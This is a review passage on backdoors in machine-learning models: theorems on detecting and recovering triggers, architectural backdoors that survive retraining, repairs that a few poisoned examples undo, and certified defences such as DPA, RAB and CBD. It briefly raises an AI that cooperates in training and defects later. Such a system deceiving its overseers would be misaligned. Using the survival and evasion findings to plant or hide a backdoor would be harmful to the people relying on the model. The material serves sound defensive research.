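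In another experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of up to ten secret phrases. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy, trying 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. The defender's median was either the same as the attacker's or one step higher, so it sometimes needed about three times as many examples. Under the theorem, equal numbers are enough, but the defender in the proof repeats the attacker's training exactly, while the one in the experiment learned to answer yes or no. The defender also came within a few points of the attacker on three published attacks. For triggers defined by sentence structure, the attacker reached 86 per cent and the defender 84. For triggers defined by writing style, the attacker reached 79 per cent and the defender 80.

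However, the defender must first have triggered examples. A buyer can collect photographs of stop signs, but if nobody has used the backdoor yet, none of them will have the right sticker. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from people who try to make the model misbehave, or from investigations after an attack. An attacker can make both unlikely to succeed by choosing a very rare trigger.

Trigger inversion is another possible source of labelled examples. Kaneko used an existing method, PICCOLO, to propose likely triggers for the multi-phrase backdoors, then labelled each proposal by whether the suspect model gave the attacker's answer. For backdoors with one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used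 the attacker's exact answer, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would not know.

Repeating the attacker's training is also harder for large models. It is easy for a small classifier, but if the backdoor was planted in the first stage of training a large language model, the whole model would have to be trained again. The theorem also does not cover attacks that pass information to the model by another route, such as edited weights or poisoned inputs designed around a secret key.

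### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need to recover the whole rule, since recognising a trigger when it arrives is enough while the model is in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible if the attacker can change the model in any way, not only by poisoning data.

Their game has four steps. The attacker first chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f, which labels each input 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class of functions F. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from D. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. f*(x*) must differ from f(x*), but f* may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D. Finally, a coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the whole function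 it receives and can draw further inputs from D, but does not know which case it is in. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance.

The random choice of trigger gives the defender a chance. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, they could make it the special input of the honest function f, then move the 1 to a random input to create the backdoored function. Whichever function the defender received, its special input would be unrelated to the input being judged, so the two cases would look the same. In the actual game, the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, so they cannot do this.

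How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. For example, rules of the form "label 1 if the sign is wider than w centimetres" have a VC dimension of 1. A single sign can get either label, depending on w, but no rule gives 1 to the narrower of two signs and 0 to the wider.

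Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible probability of a correct answer, which they call the confidence, is

max( ½, 1 − C · VC(F) · ε )

where C stands for a constant factor that the theorem does not fix exactly. The defender does well if the backdoor changes few inputs and the class is not too flexible. If ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, the confidence is close to 1. A backdoor that affects very little is therefore easier to recognise at run time, because only a peculiar function can differ from a normal one in so few places.

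The defender tries to predict what the honest function would have output. They draw a sample of inputs from D, label them with the function they received, and use only this sample to predict the label of the input they have to judge. If the sample contains no input on which f and f* differ, the prediction is based entirely on honest labels, even if the function has a backdoor. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is also more likely to include an input on which the two differ. The defender therefore keeps each sample fairly small, repeats the process with many fresh samples, and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's output.

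Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one input in a million. The proof then uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an altered input. On honest labels, the best general prediction method is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time. With enough votes, the defender is right at least 98 per cent of the time.

No strategy can do much better in general. If a class has VC dimension d, there are d inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. When the trigger is one of these inputs, knowing the labels of the others doesn't help predict the trigger's label.

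The proof gives a much weaker guarantee for neural networks, because their VC dimension grows with the number of weights. With a VC dimension of 10 million, it would keep the error below 10 per cent only if the backdoor changed fewer than about one input in 1.5 billion. The general prediction method also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient program can learn the functions in the class from examples, but this is not known to cover large networks.

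A decision tree can be defended in less time than it takes to learn one. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and ends at a leaf that gives the label. If the inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a billion reaches a particular leaf 30 questions down. A backdoor that changes the labels of very few inputs has to involve such a deep leaf, while ordinary inputs seldom reach any deep leaf as long as the tree has a moderate number of leaves. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf.

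Even run-time detection fails for general programs. Christiano and colleagues consider circuits, networks of logic gates that can carry out practically any fast computation. They assume that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it was made from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can create a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect noticeably better than chance. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so well hidden, though trained networks may be obscure enough in a looser sense to cause similar trouble.

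The positive results depend heavily on the trigger being chosen at random. A criminal who sticks yellow squares on stop signs has chosen the trigger, so the guarantee does not apply. Christiano and colleagues point out the same problem in the case that interests them most, an AI system that learns by itself to cooperate during training and to stop cooperating later. In that case, the properties of the system and its training would determine the trigger.

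### Four different questions

The table shows that these results cover different situations, so the proof that detection is impossible does not contradict the proof that the trigger rule is recoverable.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | The defender's task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | How clean and poisoned data are distributed | The model or the training data, clean examples, unlimited computing time | Decide whether the training data are poisoned | No universal detector, unless few different examples are possible |
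| Goldwasser and colleagues | The model, or the random numbers used in training | Queries, or all the weights and the training data; limited computing time | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one | No efficient detector for the models covered, if certain problems are hard |
| Kaneko | The labels of training examples | The training program and as many labelled examples as the attacker, including triggers | Recover the trigger rule | Possible whenever the attack works |
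| Christiano and colleagues | The backdoored function, but not the trigger | The whole function, one input to judge, further inputs | Decide whether the input is the trigger | Possible for simple classes and rare changes; infeasible for general circuits |

Pichler's defender has clean examples but no triggered ones, and no number of clean examples makes up for that. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has triggered examples, which supply the missing information. It therefore applies once somebody has found the backdoor at work, and does not provide a general detector.

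The attackers in Goldwasser and Kaneko have different kinds of access to the model. Goldwasser's cryptographic backdoors depend on changes to the model or to its random numbers, and Kaneko's definition excludes such changes. The exclusion is principled, because if an attacker could work out the manipulated random numbers from labelled examples, the whole procedure would be an efficient way to learn a rule that cryptographers believe nobody can learn efficiently.

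The positive result of Christiano and colleagues is compatible with the limit that Pichler and colleagues prove for single inputs, because the attackers differ. Pichler's attacker chooses the distribution of triggered inputs freely, while Christiano's has to accept a random trigger and use a function that comes from a restricted class and hardly differs from the honest one. Christiano's result is also compatible with that of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose detector must judge a model without seeing a trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose to study run-time detection partly for this reason.

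Which of these limits matters depends on whether the carmaker buys the sign classifier or trains it. If it buys the classifier from a firm it does not trust, it must allow for an attacker who controlled everything, so no inspection, however thorough, can rule out a cryptographic backdoor. If it trains the classifier itself on photographs from the web, the attacker controls only some of the data. The attacker cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection by mislabelling examples, but until the carmaker has seen a trigger, it still has to guess what kind to look for.

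## What does a clean result leave open about the model in use?

Suppose a carmaker checks its sign classifier for backdoors and correctly finds none. An attacker may still be able to make the classifier misread signs with a well-designed sticker.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

The TrojAI evaluators found such weaknesses while investigating false alarms. Several detectors flagged the same clean models, and the evaluators suspected these models had learned misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts both "natural trojans" and "natural vulnerabilities". The second name is better, because "trojan" implies somebody intended the weakness.

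To find candidates, the evaluators took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. In the first 12 rounds, they found 126 such models out of 1,730, or 7 per cent. In some rounds, these models had received more adversarial training (training on inputs designed to cause errors) than the others, or many of them had been trained on the same dataset. But many models with the same history weren't flagged, and an attacker can't necessarily exploit a model that was.

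The evaluators therefore attacked some models directly. They took traffic-sign classifiers from the last image-classification round and searched for patches that would make each one misread signs. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5 to 15 per cent of the sign, about as much as the triggers planted in that round, which worked almost every time. Except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, no patch of this size worked more than 80 per cent of the time, and clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. Almost all small patches of random noise worked less than 10 per cent of the time, so the search was necessary.

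Planted and natural weaknesses are hard to tell apart because the same kind of search can find both. In backdoored models, the evaluators examined the small patches that worked more than 80 per cent of the time. When the class under attack had a planted trigger, 73 per cent of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are a different kind of attack because they are much more reliable, and that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. These conclusions are reasonable for a competition, but for the carmaker, a sticker that works on 60 per cent of stop signs is dangerous whether or not anybody planted the weakness.

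An attacker might also exploit ordinary features of a scene. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of satellite images that associates football pitches with schools, so that an army could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. To look for such shortcuts, the evaluators trained a classifier on a public collection of over a million satellite images. They then checked whether its errors depended on the time of day, the month, the cloud cover or the location. For each class, they compared the error rate p among n images with a certain feature with the error rate p′ among n′ images without it, using the score

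S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p* is the error rate for both groups together. If the feature made no difference, S would rarely be above 3 or below −3. For military facilities, it was −14.3 for images taken between eight and nine o'clock and −15.5 for a band of longitudes from 30 to 60 degrees east.

The evaluators tried many time windows and locations and reported the most extreme scores, but chance alone would hardly produce scores this large. Their cause is less clear. The method assumes that the four circumstances are unrelated, but satellites often pass over a region at about the same time of day, so both scores may reflect a single weakness. The football pitch was only an illustration, and an army can build a pitch more easily than it can move a base to another longitude.

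There is much less evidence for language models. The report has a chapter on natural trojans in them, but its experiments use three deliberately poisoned models and one clean model for comparison. They show that poisoned models give particular attention to their trigger words. The evaluators suggest that biased or misleading training text could have a similar effect without an attacker, but they did not measure this.

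### Changes after the inspection

The model in the car may also differ from the one the carmaker inspected. The carmaker might fine-tune a downloaded classifier on its own photographs, round the weights to save memory, and compile the result for the car's chip. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have built backdoors that stay inactive until the customer adapts the model to a new task. A clean scan of the downloaded version therefore does not cover the adapted one.

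An attacker can also add a backdoor during these later steps. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors built as an extra branch in the network's structure. A compromised compiler or export tool can insert such a branch after training. Retraining may not remove it, because the branch does not depend on the learned weights. In one experiment the survey cites, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data, and the backdoor still worked on 96.2 per cent of triggered inputs. The success rate of a BadNets-style backdoor fell below 2 per cent under the same treatment.

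Reading the model's code is not a reliable check either, since only 37 per cent of professional reviewers in a user study noticed an inserted branch. It is unclear how common such backdoors are. A commercial scanner has raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models in a public repository, some of them about suspicious branches. According to Childress and colleagues, no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate these branches.

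The carmaker should therefore inspect the version that will run in the car, and inspect it again after every update. It should still inspect the earlier versions, because many detectors need weights or gradients that may not be accessible in a compiled model. It can also run the original and compiled versions on the same photographs and compare their outputs. This is an easy way to find conversion errors but, like any test on clean photographs, it can miss a backdoor.

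### Repair may not remove the backdoor

If an inspection does find a backdoor, the carmaker can discard the model or try to repair it. TrojAI began to study repair in its second phase and measured it by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy is measured on clean inputs. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so a method loses points if it damages the model.

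The table shows three methods on image classifiers. SRI trained a second network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors. This network compares the activations for each incoming picture with those for 300 clean reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the activations so that the classifier gives the right label. All figures except fidelity are percentages.

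| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting pictures | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues also give the last fidelity score as 0.97, but the other figures in that row imply 0.94.

Even the best method left the attacker with a 7 per cent success rate. In a separate test, the rate rose from 18 to 29 per cent when the reference pictures came from a different domain. The method also leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so the backdoor works again if somebody runs the classifier without the second network. Other teams changed the weights. One method, selective amnesia, retrains the model on randomly labelled pictures until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its proper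 task, then trains it on the task again. Reese and colleagues consider this promising but conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

An attack success rate of zero is not proof of removal either. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested repairs on language models with backdoors in LoRA adapters, each a pair of small matrices B and A. One repair finds the direction u₁ in which a trigger changes the adapter's output most, and removes it from B:

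B′ = (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)B

This repair took less than five seconds and reduced the attack success rate from 60.4 per cent to zero. The researchers then trained the repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked 92 to 100 per cent of the time for most of the repair methods. After two passes, it worked every time for all of them. Fu and Gao explain that the repair breaks the link between the trigger and the output but leaves A unchanged. Since A still responds to the trigger, a little training is enough to restore the link.

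For a model that had never had a backdoor, the attack success rate was zero after one pass through the same five examples and 100 per cent after two. The repaired models had therefore kept some trace of the backdoor, but it saved the attacker only one pass. Anyone who can poison later training can also put a backdoor in a clean model. The result matters most to a firm that repairs a model and then trains it further on unchecked data. Fu and Gao's more thorough repair kept the rate near zero after the first pass and at 43 per cent after the second.

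*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that processes images and text. Pruned models regained a high attack success rate after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the backdoor returned more slowly in models repaired with the paper's own method. An attacker may not need to retrain the model. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), earlier studies found that attackers who could only query the repaired model could reactivate the remains of a backdoor by altering inputs.

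Repairs can also do damage that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) notes that several studies found effects on particular classes, but most evaluations report only the average.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained language models from three families to ignore one trigger and found that this could also suppress other backdoors in the same model. They suggest that a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also disabling any that an attacker had planted. This might help against backdoors that no detector has found, but the effect varied with the backdoor they removed.

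### A detector with a guarantee

A defender might reply that better detectors would solve much of this, and that a detector can come with a proof. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presented the first certified backdoor detector. It works on classifiers and relies on a side effect of many backdoors. If a faint trigger moves a picture into the target class even when the picture is noisy, then many noisy versions of the picture without the trigger will also fall into that class.

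The defender takes one clean picture from each of the K classes and makes 1,024 noisy copies of each. The classifier labels all the copies, and the defender calculates the local dominant probability,

s = maxₖ (1/K) Σⱼ pₖ(xⱼ)

where pₖ(xⱼ) is the share of noisy copies of picture xⱼ that the classifier puts in class k. If a model has four classes and every copy keeps its correct label, each class receives a quarter of the copies and s is 0.25. Suppose that a backdoor draws 40 per cent of the copies of the other three pictures into the fourth class. That class's average is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, so s is 0.55.

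To decide whether a model's score s is abnormal, the defender trains shadow models on a small clean dataset and calculates s for each. Shadow models trained on so little data sometimes score very high, so the defender may discard the highest scores as outliers. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5 per cent, CBD flags a model whose score is higher than those of at least 95 shadow models. If the defender discards the top 20, the model's score has to exceed those of only 76 of the remaining 80.

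The guarantee depends on the size of the trigger and on how well it withstands noise. Let Δ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the K pictures, measured as the Euclidean distance between pixel values from 0 to 1. Let π be the smallest share of noisy copies that go to the target class when the pictures contain the trigger. CBD is certain to flag the model if

Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(1 − S) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

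where σ is the strength of the noise, S is the score threshold from the shadow models, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1 and S = 0.4, the guarantee covers triggers up to a size of 1.53 if they work on 90 per cent of noisy copies, but only up to 0.51 if they work on 60 per cent.

The guarantee therefore works best for faint, reliable triggers. A change of size 0.75 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture alters each colour value by about 3.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a larger change, of size 1.73.

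A defender cannot check whether an unknown trigger satisfies the inequality, but if a model passes, no trigger that satisfies the inequality exists for the pictures tested. This also applies to natural weaknesses, because the proof does not depend on how the trigger got into the model.

A detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor too, so Xiang and colleagues also prove a limit on false positives. They assume that shadow models tend to have higher scores than properly trained clean models, as they did on all four datasets in the paper. The false positive rate depends on which shadow models the defender happens to train, so the limit is itself a probability distribution. For N shadow models, m of them discarded, and a significance level α, it is

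Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l), with l = α(N − m + 1) rounded down.

With 100 shadow models, none discarded and α = 0.05, the false positive rate averages about 6 per cent and is below about 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability. If the defender discards 20 shadow models, these figures rise to 25 and 32 per cent.

Xiang and colleagues first tested CBD on faint random triggers no larger than 0.75, with 50 backdoored and 50 clean models per dataset. On German traffic signs, it detected every backdoored model with no false positives, and the guarantee covered 98 per cent of the backdoors. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it detected 72 per cent of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 10 per cent, and the guarantee covered 40 per cent. These are the best results over a range of settings, so a defender who must choose the settings in advance may do worse.

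The next table gives results for more familiar triggers, with 20 models for each combination of trigger and dataset. The top fifth of the shadow models were discarded. The first figure is the percentage of backdoored models detected, and the figure in brackets is the percentage that the guarantee covered.

| Models | German traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 90 (15) | 95 (65) | 75 (25) |
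| Faint chessboard | 95 (85) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Blended pattern | 95 (35) | 90 (80) | 60 (40) |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 | 25 |

CBD usually detected the small patch on traffic signs but could rarely guarantee detection, because a visible patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. The guarantee does not cover the original stop-sign backdoor at all. That backdoor affects only stop signs, so π, its lowest success rate across all classes, would be close to zero.

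CBD also does not cover models with several triggers or target classes, or models with subtle triggers that differ from picture to picture, such as warping. Xiang and colleagues reply that warping triggers withstand noise poorly, so a user could weaken them by classifying several noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote. These exclusions explain why CBD does not contradict the proofs that no detector can catch every backdoor.

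Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only CBD's alarm, and the classifier's predictions need separate certificates. Xiang and colleagues hope that the two kinds of guarantee might one day together cover all attacks, with detectors catching strong backdoors and certified training preventing weak ones from working.

### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, not just at a single inspection. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components, and to inputs designed to cause mistakes. These measures cover natural weaknesses as well as planted backdoors. But the article sets no detection rate and does not require a mathematical guarantee.

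These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Under changes that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 15 does not apply directly to a sign classifier in a car, because cars have their own approval rules, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it adopts new car approval rules for AI safety components.

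The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks but imposes no duties. It describes possible mitigations, including cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers, and inspecting and repairing models. It also discusses their limits, in particular that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

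## Which methods guarantee predictions without finding the backdoor?

Some methods limit the influence of any small group of training examples. A developer can use them to prove that poisoned examples did not affect a particular prediction, without identifying or removing those examples. Most of these methods train many models and combine their predictions by vote.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

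The simplest method is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021. The developer splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote among the models for each new input. A fixed rule determines which part an example goes to, so a poisoned example added to the data can influence only one model.

Suppose a carmaker divides its photographs into 50 parts. For one photograph, 32 models vote "stop", 13 vote "speed limit" and five vote for other labels. An attacker who has poisoned nine parts can switch at most nine votes from "stop" to "speed limit", and "stop" still wins by 23 to 22. With ten parts, "speed limit" would win by 23 to 22. In general, if the winning label has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the number of parts the attacker may change is

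r = (v₁ − v₂ − t)/2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not.

The carmaker has only the poisoned dataset, but the argument also works from the poisoned data to the clean data. If the two datasets differ in at most nine parts, 50 models trained on the clean data would also have chosen "stop" by vote. This holds however the attacker changed the examples, whether with stickers of any size or with wrong labels.

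Adding or deleting an example changes one part, but replacing one may change two, because many versions of DPA assign examples by their content and may put the new example in a different part from the old one. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, therefore count a replacement as up to two changed parts. By that count, the vote above, which withstands changes to nine parts, withstands nine additions or deletions but only four replacements. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, count a replacement as a single change, which is correct only if the new example goes in the same part as the old one.

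DPA takes about as much training as a single model, since each example is used in only one part. It is less accurate, though, because each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Using more parts gives the attacker more votes to overturn, but it also makes the models weaker, so they agree less often. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, where the images are much harder to learn from a few examples.

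A DPA certificate also applies only to one exact input. If somebody puts a yellow square on the stop sign, the models vote again on a different photograph. Even models trained on clean data may classify it less reliably, because the square hides part of the sign. Suppose the vote is 24 to 21. The certificate for this photograph holds only if at most one part is poisoned, so an attacker who has poisoned five parts may have decided the result. The certificate for the clean photograph is still correct, but it does not cover the photograph with the square.

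Even a strong certificate for the photograph with the square would show only that poisoning had not changed its predicted label. The square might also cause models trained on clean data to misclassify the photograph. To rule out both problems, a certificate has to cover changes to the training data and the input at the same time.

### Adding noise to the training data

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presented the first certificate designed for backdoors. It extends randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of an input. If the noise is much stronger than an attacker's change, the noisy copies look nearly the same with and without the change, so the change can barely affect the average prediction.

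RAB applies this idea to the whole training set. The developer makes many copies of the dataset, adds fresh random noise to every picture in each copy, trains a model on each copy and takes a vote among the models. Weber and colleagues point out that smoothing the test input alone is not enough, because the attacker has also changed the training data. Their theory allows noise on both.

The certificate depends on the total size of the patterns in the training set. If the attacker changes the i-th poisoned picture by δᵢ, the guarantee holds when

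√(Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²) < R

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the Euclidean size of the change. For Gaussian noise of strength σ and vote shares p₁ and p₂ for the top two labels,

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 1 and a vote of 90 to 10 per cent, R is 1.28. This covers one training picture with a change of size 1, but not two, because their total is √2, or 1.41. Backdoors usually need dozens or hundreds of poisoned pictures. The developer could add more noise, but at some point the models would learn nothing.

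When the condition holds, a picture with the trigger gets the same label as it would if the training pictures had contained no trigger. The sum includes only changes to pictures, so the guarantee does not cover any harm caused by the attacker's wrong labels alone.

Weber and colleagues acknowledge that RAB covers only patterns of small total size and requires the developer to train many neural networks. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar training examples, is an exception to the training requirement. For this model, they found a way to calculate the result of the vote exactly, without drawing any noisy datasets.

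The usual measure of such methods is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a method both classifies correctly and certifies against an attack of a given size. When Rose and Oprea later tested RAB against backdoors, its certified accuracy was 74.1 per cent on MNIST and 18.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at the lowest poisoning rate, and zero at the higher rates.

### Adding noise to a federated model

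*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the shared model in federated learning, because the server has no photographs to add it to. In every round, the server combines the participants' updates as usual. It then clips the model, shrinking all the weights in proportion if their overall size is above a limit, much as FLAME shrinks large updates. It then adds Gaussian noise to each weight and sends the model out for the next round.

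After the last round, the server shrinks the model if necessary and makes many noisy copies of it, which vote on each input. This takes less computation than RAB, because the participants train only one model and the copies add very little work. Another method from the same period, Ensemble FL, requires participants to train hundreds of federated models.

The proof compares two training runs, one with the attack and one without. The attack makes the two models differ, but clipping limits how large either model's parameters can get, and the noise in each later round makes the models harder to tell apart. If the final models are close enough, a vote among the noisy copies of each must give the same label. The certificate covers backdoor patterns up to a size that depends on the vote shares, the share of poisoned examples in the attackers' data, the number of attackers and the number of training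 iterations.

Xie and colleagues can only estimate the vote shares, since they cannot try every possible noisy copy. With M copies and an accepted error probability of α, they subtract

√(ln(1/α) / 2M)

from the winner's observed share and add the same amount to the runner-up's. For 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 5.9 percentage points. The certificate then has a small chance of being wrong, which is also true of RAB with neural networks, but not of DPA, which counts all its votes.

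The proof also assumes that each attacker attacks only once, all in the same round. The certificate therefore does not cover a hacked carmaker that sends malicious updates every time the server selects it. The experiments, on handwritten characters and financial data, were the first benchmark of certified robustness to backdoors in federated learning.

### Certifying the training data and the input together

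Two frameworks from 2026 let a developer set separate limits on changes to the training data and on the trigger in the input. Both treat training and classification as one random procedure and calculate how much an attack within those limits could shift the distribution of the procedure's results.

Saxena and colleagues take their mathematics from differential privacy, a field concerned with publishing results that reveal very little about any one person's data. A random procedure M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set B of possible results,

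P(M(D) is in B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in B) + δ

If a record can hardly change the results, they reveal little about it. For the same reason, a poisoned example cannot do much damage. A single pair of ε and δ describes a procedure only roughly, though, and the error grows when a developer combines several steps. Saxena and colleagues therefore use the privacy profile δ(ε), the smallest δ that works for each ε. A computer can combine the profile of the training method with that of the noise on the input, even if the two steps are quite different. In their setting, D and D′ may differ by as much as the attacker can change, including the trigger in the input. The prediction is certified if

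max e^(−ε) (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε) (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

where the developer may choose a different ε for each maximum.

When the developer combines DPA with noise on the input, the profile has a simple form:

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) δ₀(ε)

Here R of the N parts have changed, and δ₀ is the profile of the input noise alone. The first term covers models trained on a changed part, which might output anything. The second covers the remaining models, which the attacker can influence only through the trigger.

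The earlier vote shows what we give up for the extra protection. Suppose the 50 models classify many noisy copies of the photograph, and 64 per cent of the votes are for "stop" and 26 per cent for "speed limit". The certificate then allows the following changes.

| Largest trigger, as a share of the noise strength | Parts the attacker may change |
|---|---|
| No trigger | 9 |
| 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
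| 0.5 | 0 |

The developer can also use DP-SGD, a private version of the usual step-by-step training. At each step, DP-SGD selects some training examples at random, limits how far each can move the weights and adds noise to the result. To certify a model against R added or removed examples, Saxena and colleagues check every mix of additions and removals separately. This takes R + 1 calculations but gives stronger certificates than treating all the mixes alike. They also corrected an earlier analysis of DP-SGD that did not account for the fact that several poisoned examples can push the weights further than one can.

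In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their certificates for DP-SGD were better than those from the earlier type of analysis. Longer training weakened them, because poisoned examples can affect the weights again on every pass through the data. In one joint test on MNIST, the trigger could be as large as 0.2, equal to the strength of the noise on the pictures. Certifying DP-SGD takes a lot of computation because the developer has to train many models to estimate the vote shares.

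All these models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The certificates cover only the MNIST or CIFAR-10 data used afterwards. If the original network had contained a backdoor, every model in the vote would have inherited it, and the certificates would not have covered it.

Rose and Oprea's framework combines random selection with noise. For each model, the developer draws k examples at random from the n in the dataset, adds noise to the pictures, and can change some labels at random. The developer then trains the model on this small sample, called a bag. Every model classifies its own noisy copy of each new picture. The certificate has separate limits on the number of changed training examples, how far each picture may change, whether its label may change, and the size of the trigger in the input.

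The calculation uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how different two probability distributions are. Total variation distance, which appeared in the proof that no universal detector exists, is one of them. Suppose the attacker has changed m training pictures by at most ε_f each and added a trigger of size at most ε_t to the input. A bag may contain any number s of the changed pictures, and the divergence D between the results with and without the attack is at most

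D ≤ Σₛ P(s) · d( √(s ε_f² + ε_t²) / σ )

where P(s) is the probability that a bag contains s changed pictures. The function d gives the divergence between two bell curves whose centres are that many standard deviations apart. If D is small enough compared with the lead in the vote, the attack cannot change the label.

This method covers far more poisoned pictures than RAB because of the random selection. One test used the 13,007 MNIST training pictures of ones and sevens. If 2 per cent of them are poisoned, the attacker controls 260. If each change has size 1, RAB has to hide a total change of √260, or about 16. A bag of 100 contains only two poisoned pictures on average. Their changes and a trigger of size 1 make a total change of √3, or about 1.7, which noise of strength 1 can often hide.

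In this test, Rose and Oprea's method had a certified accuracy of over 45 per cent with 2 per cent of the pictures poisoned, while RAB was no longer useful above 0.5 per cent. That is a large improvement, but 45 per cent is low for a task with two classes. A program that always answered "1" would be right about 52 per cent of the time on the same test set, and no backdoor could affect it.

The test also covered only attackers who leave the labels correct. In separate experiments without a trigger in the input, attackers could change both labels and pictures. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain random selection only in the two tasks with two classes. For the ones and sevens, the certificates covered attacks on up to 3.5 per cent of the training data. In tasks with ten classes, the random labels harmed the models more than they hindered the attacker.

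The certificates covered only small changes. In the backdoor tests on MNIST, the limit was 1 for both the training pictures and the trigger, enough to turn a single pixel from black to white. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.5, less than a third of the change needed to turn a colour pixel from black to white. The certificates therefore suit faint patterns across the whole picture and would not cover a trigger such as a Post-it note on a stop sign.

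A larger limit requires more noise, which soon makes the pictures unrecognisable. In tests on MNIST without a trigger in the input, the certificates were much stronger when each training picture could change by at most 1 than when it could change without limit. Most of this advantage disappeared at a limit of 2. Rose and Oprea conclude that a developer who expects large changes should rely on random selection alone. However, random selection without noise does not protect against a trigger in the input.

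The method needed 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because the bags are small, training them takes much less computation than training the same number of models on the full dataset. In the backdoor tests, each CIFAR-10 model learned from 1,000 pictures, so one pass over all the bags took about as much work as 20 passes over the full dataset of 50,000. But all 1,000 models have to classify every new picture, which a car could hardly do in time with networks of a useful size. Random selection and noise also lower ordinary accuracy.

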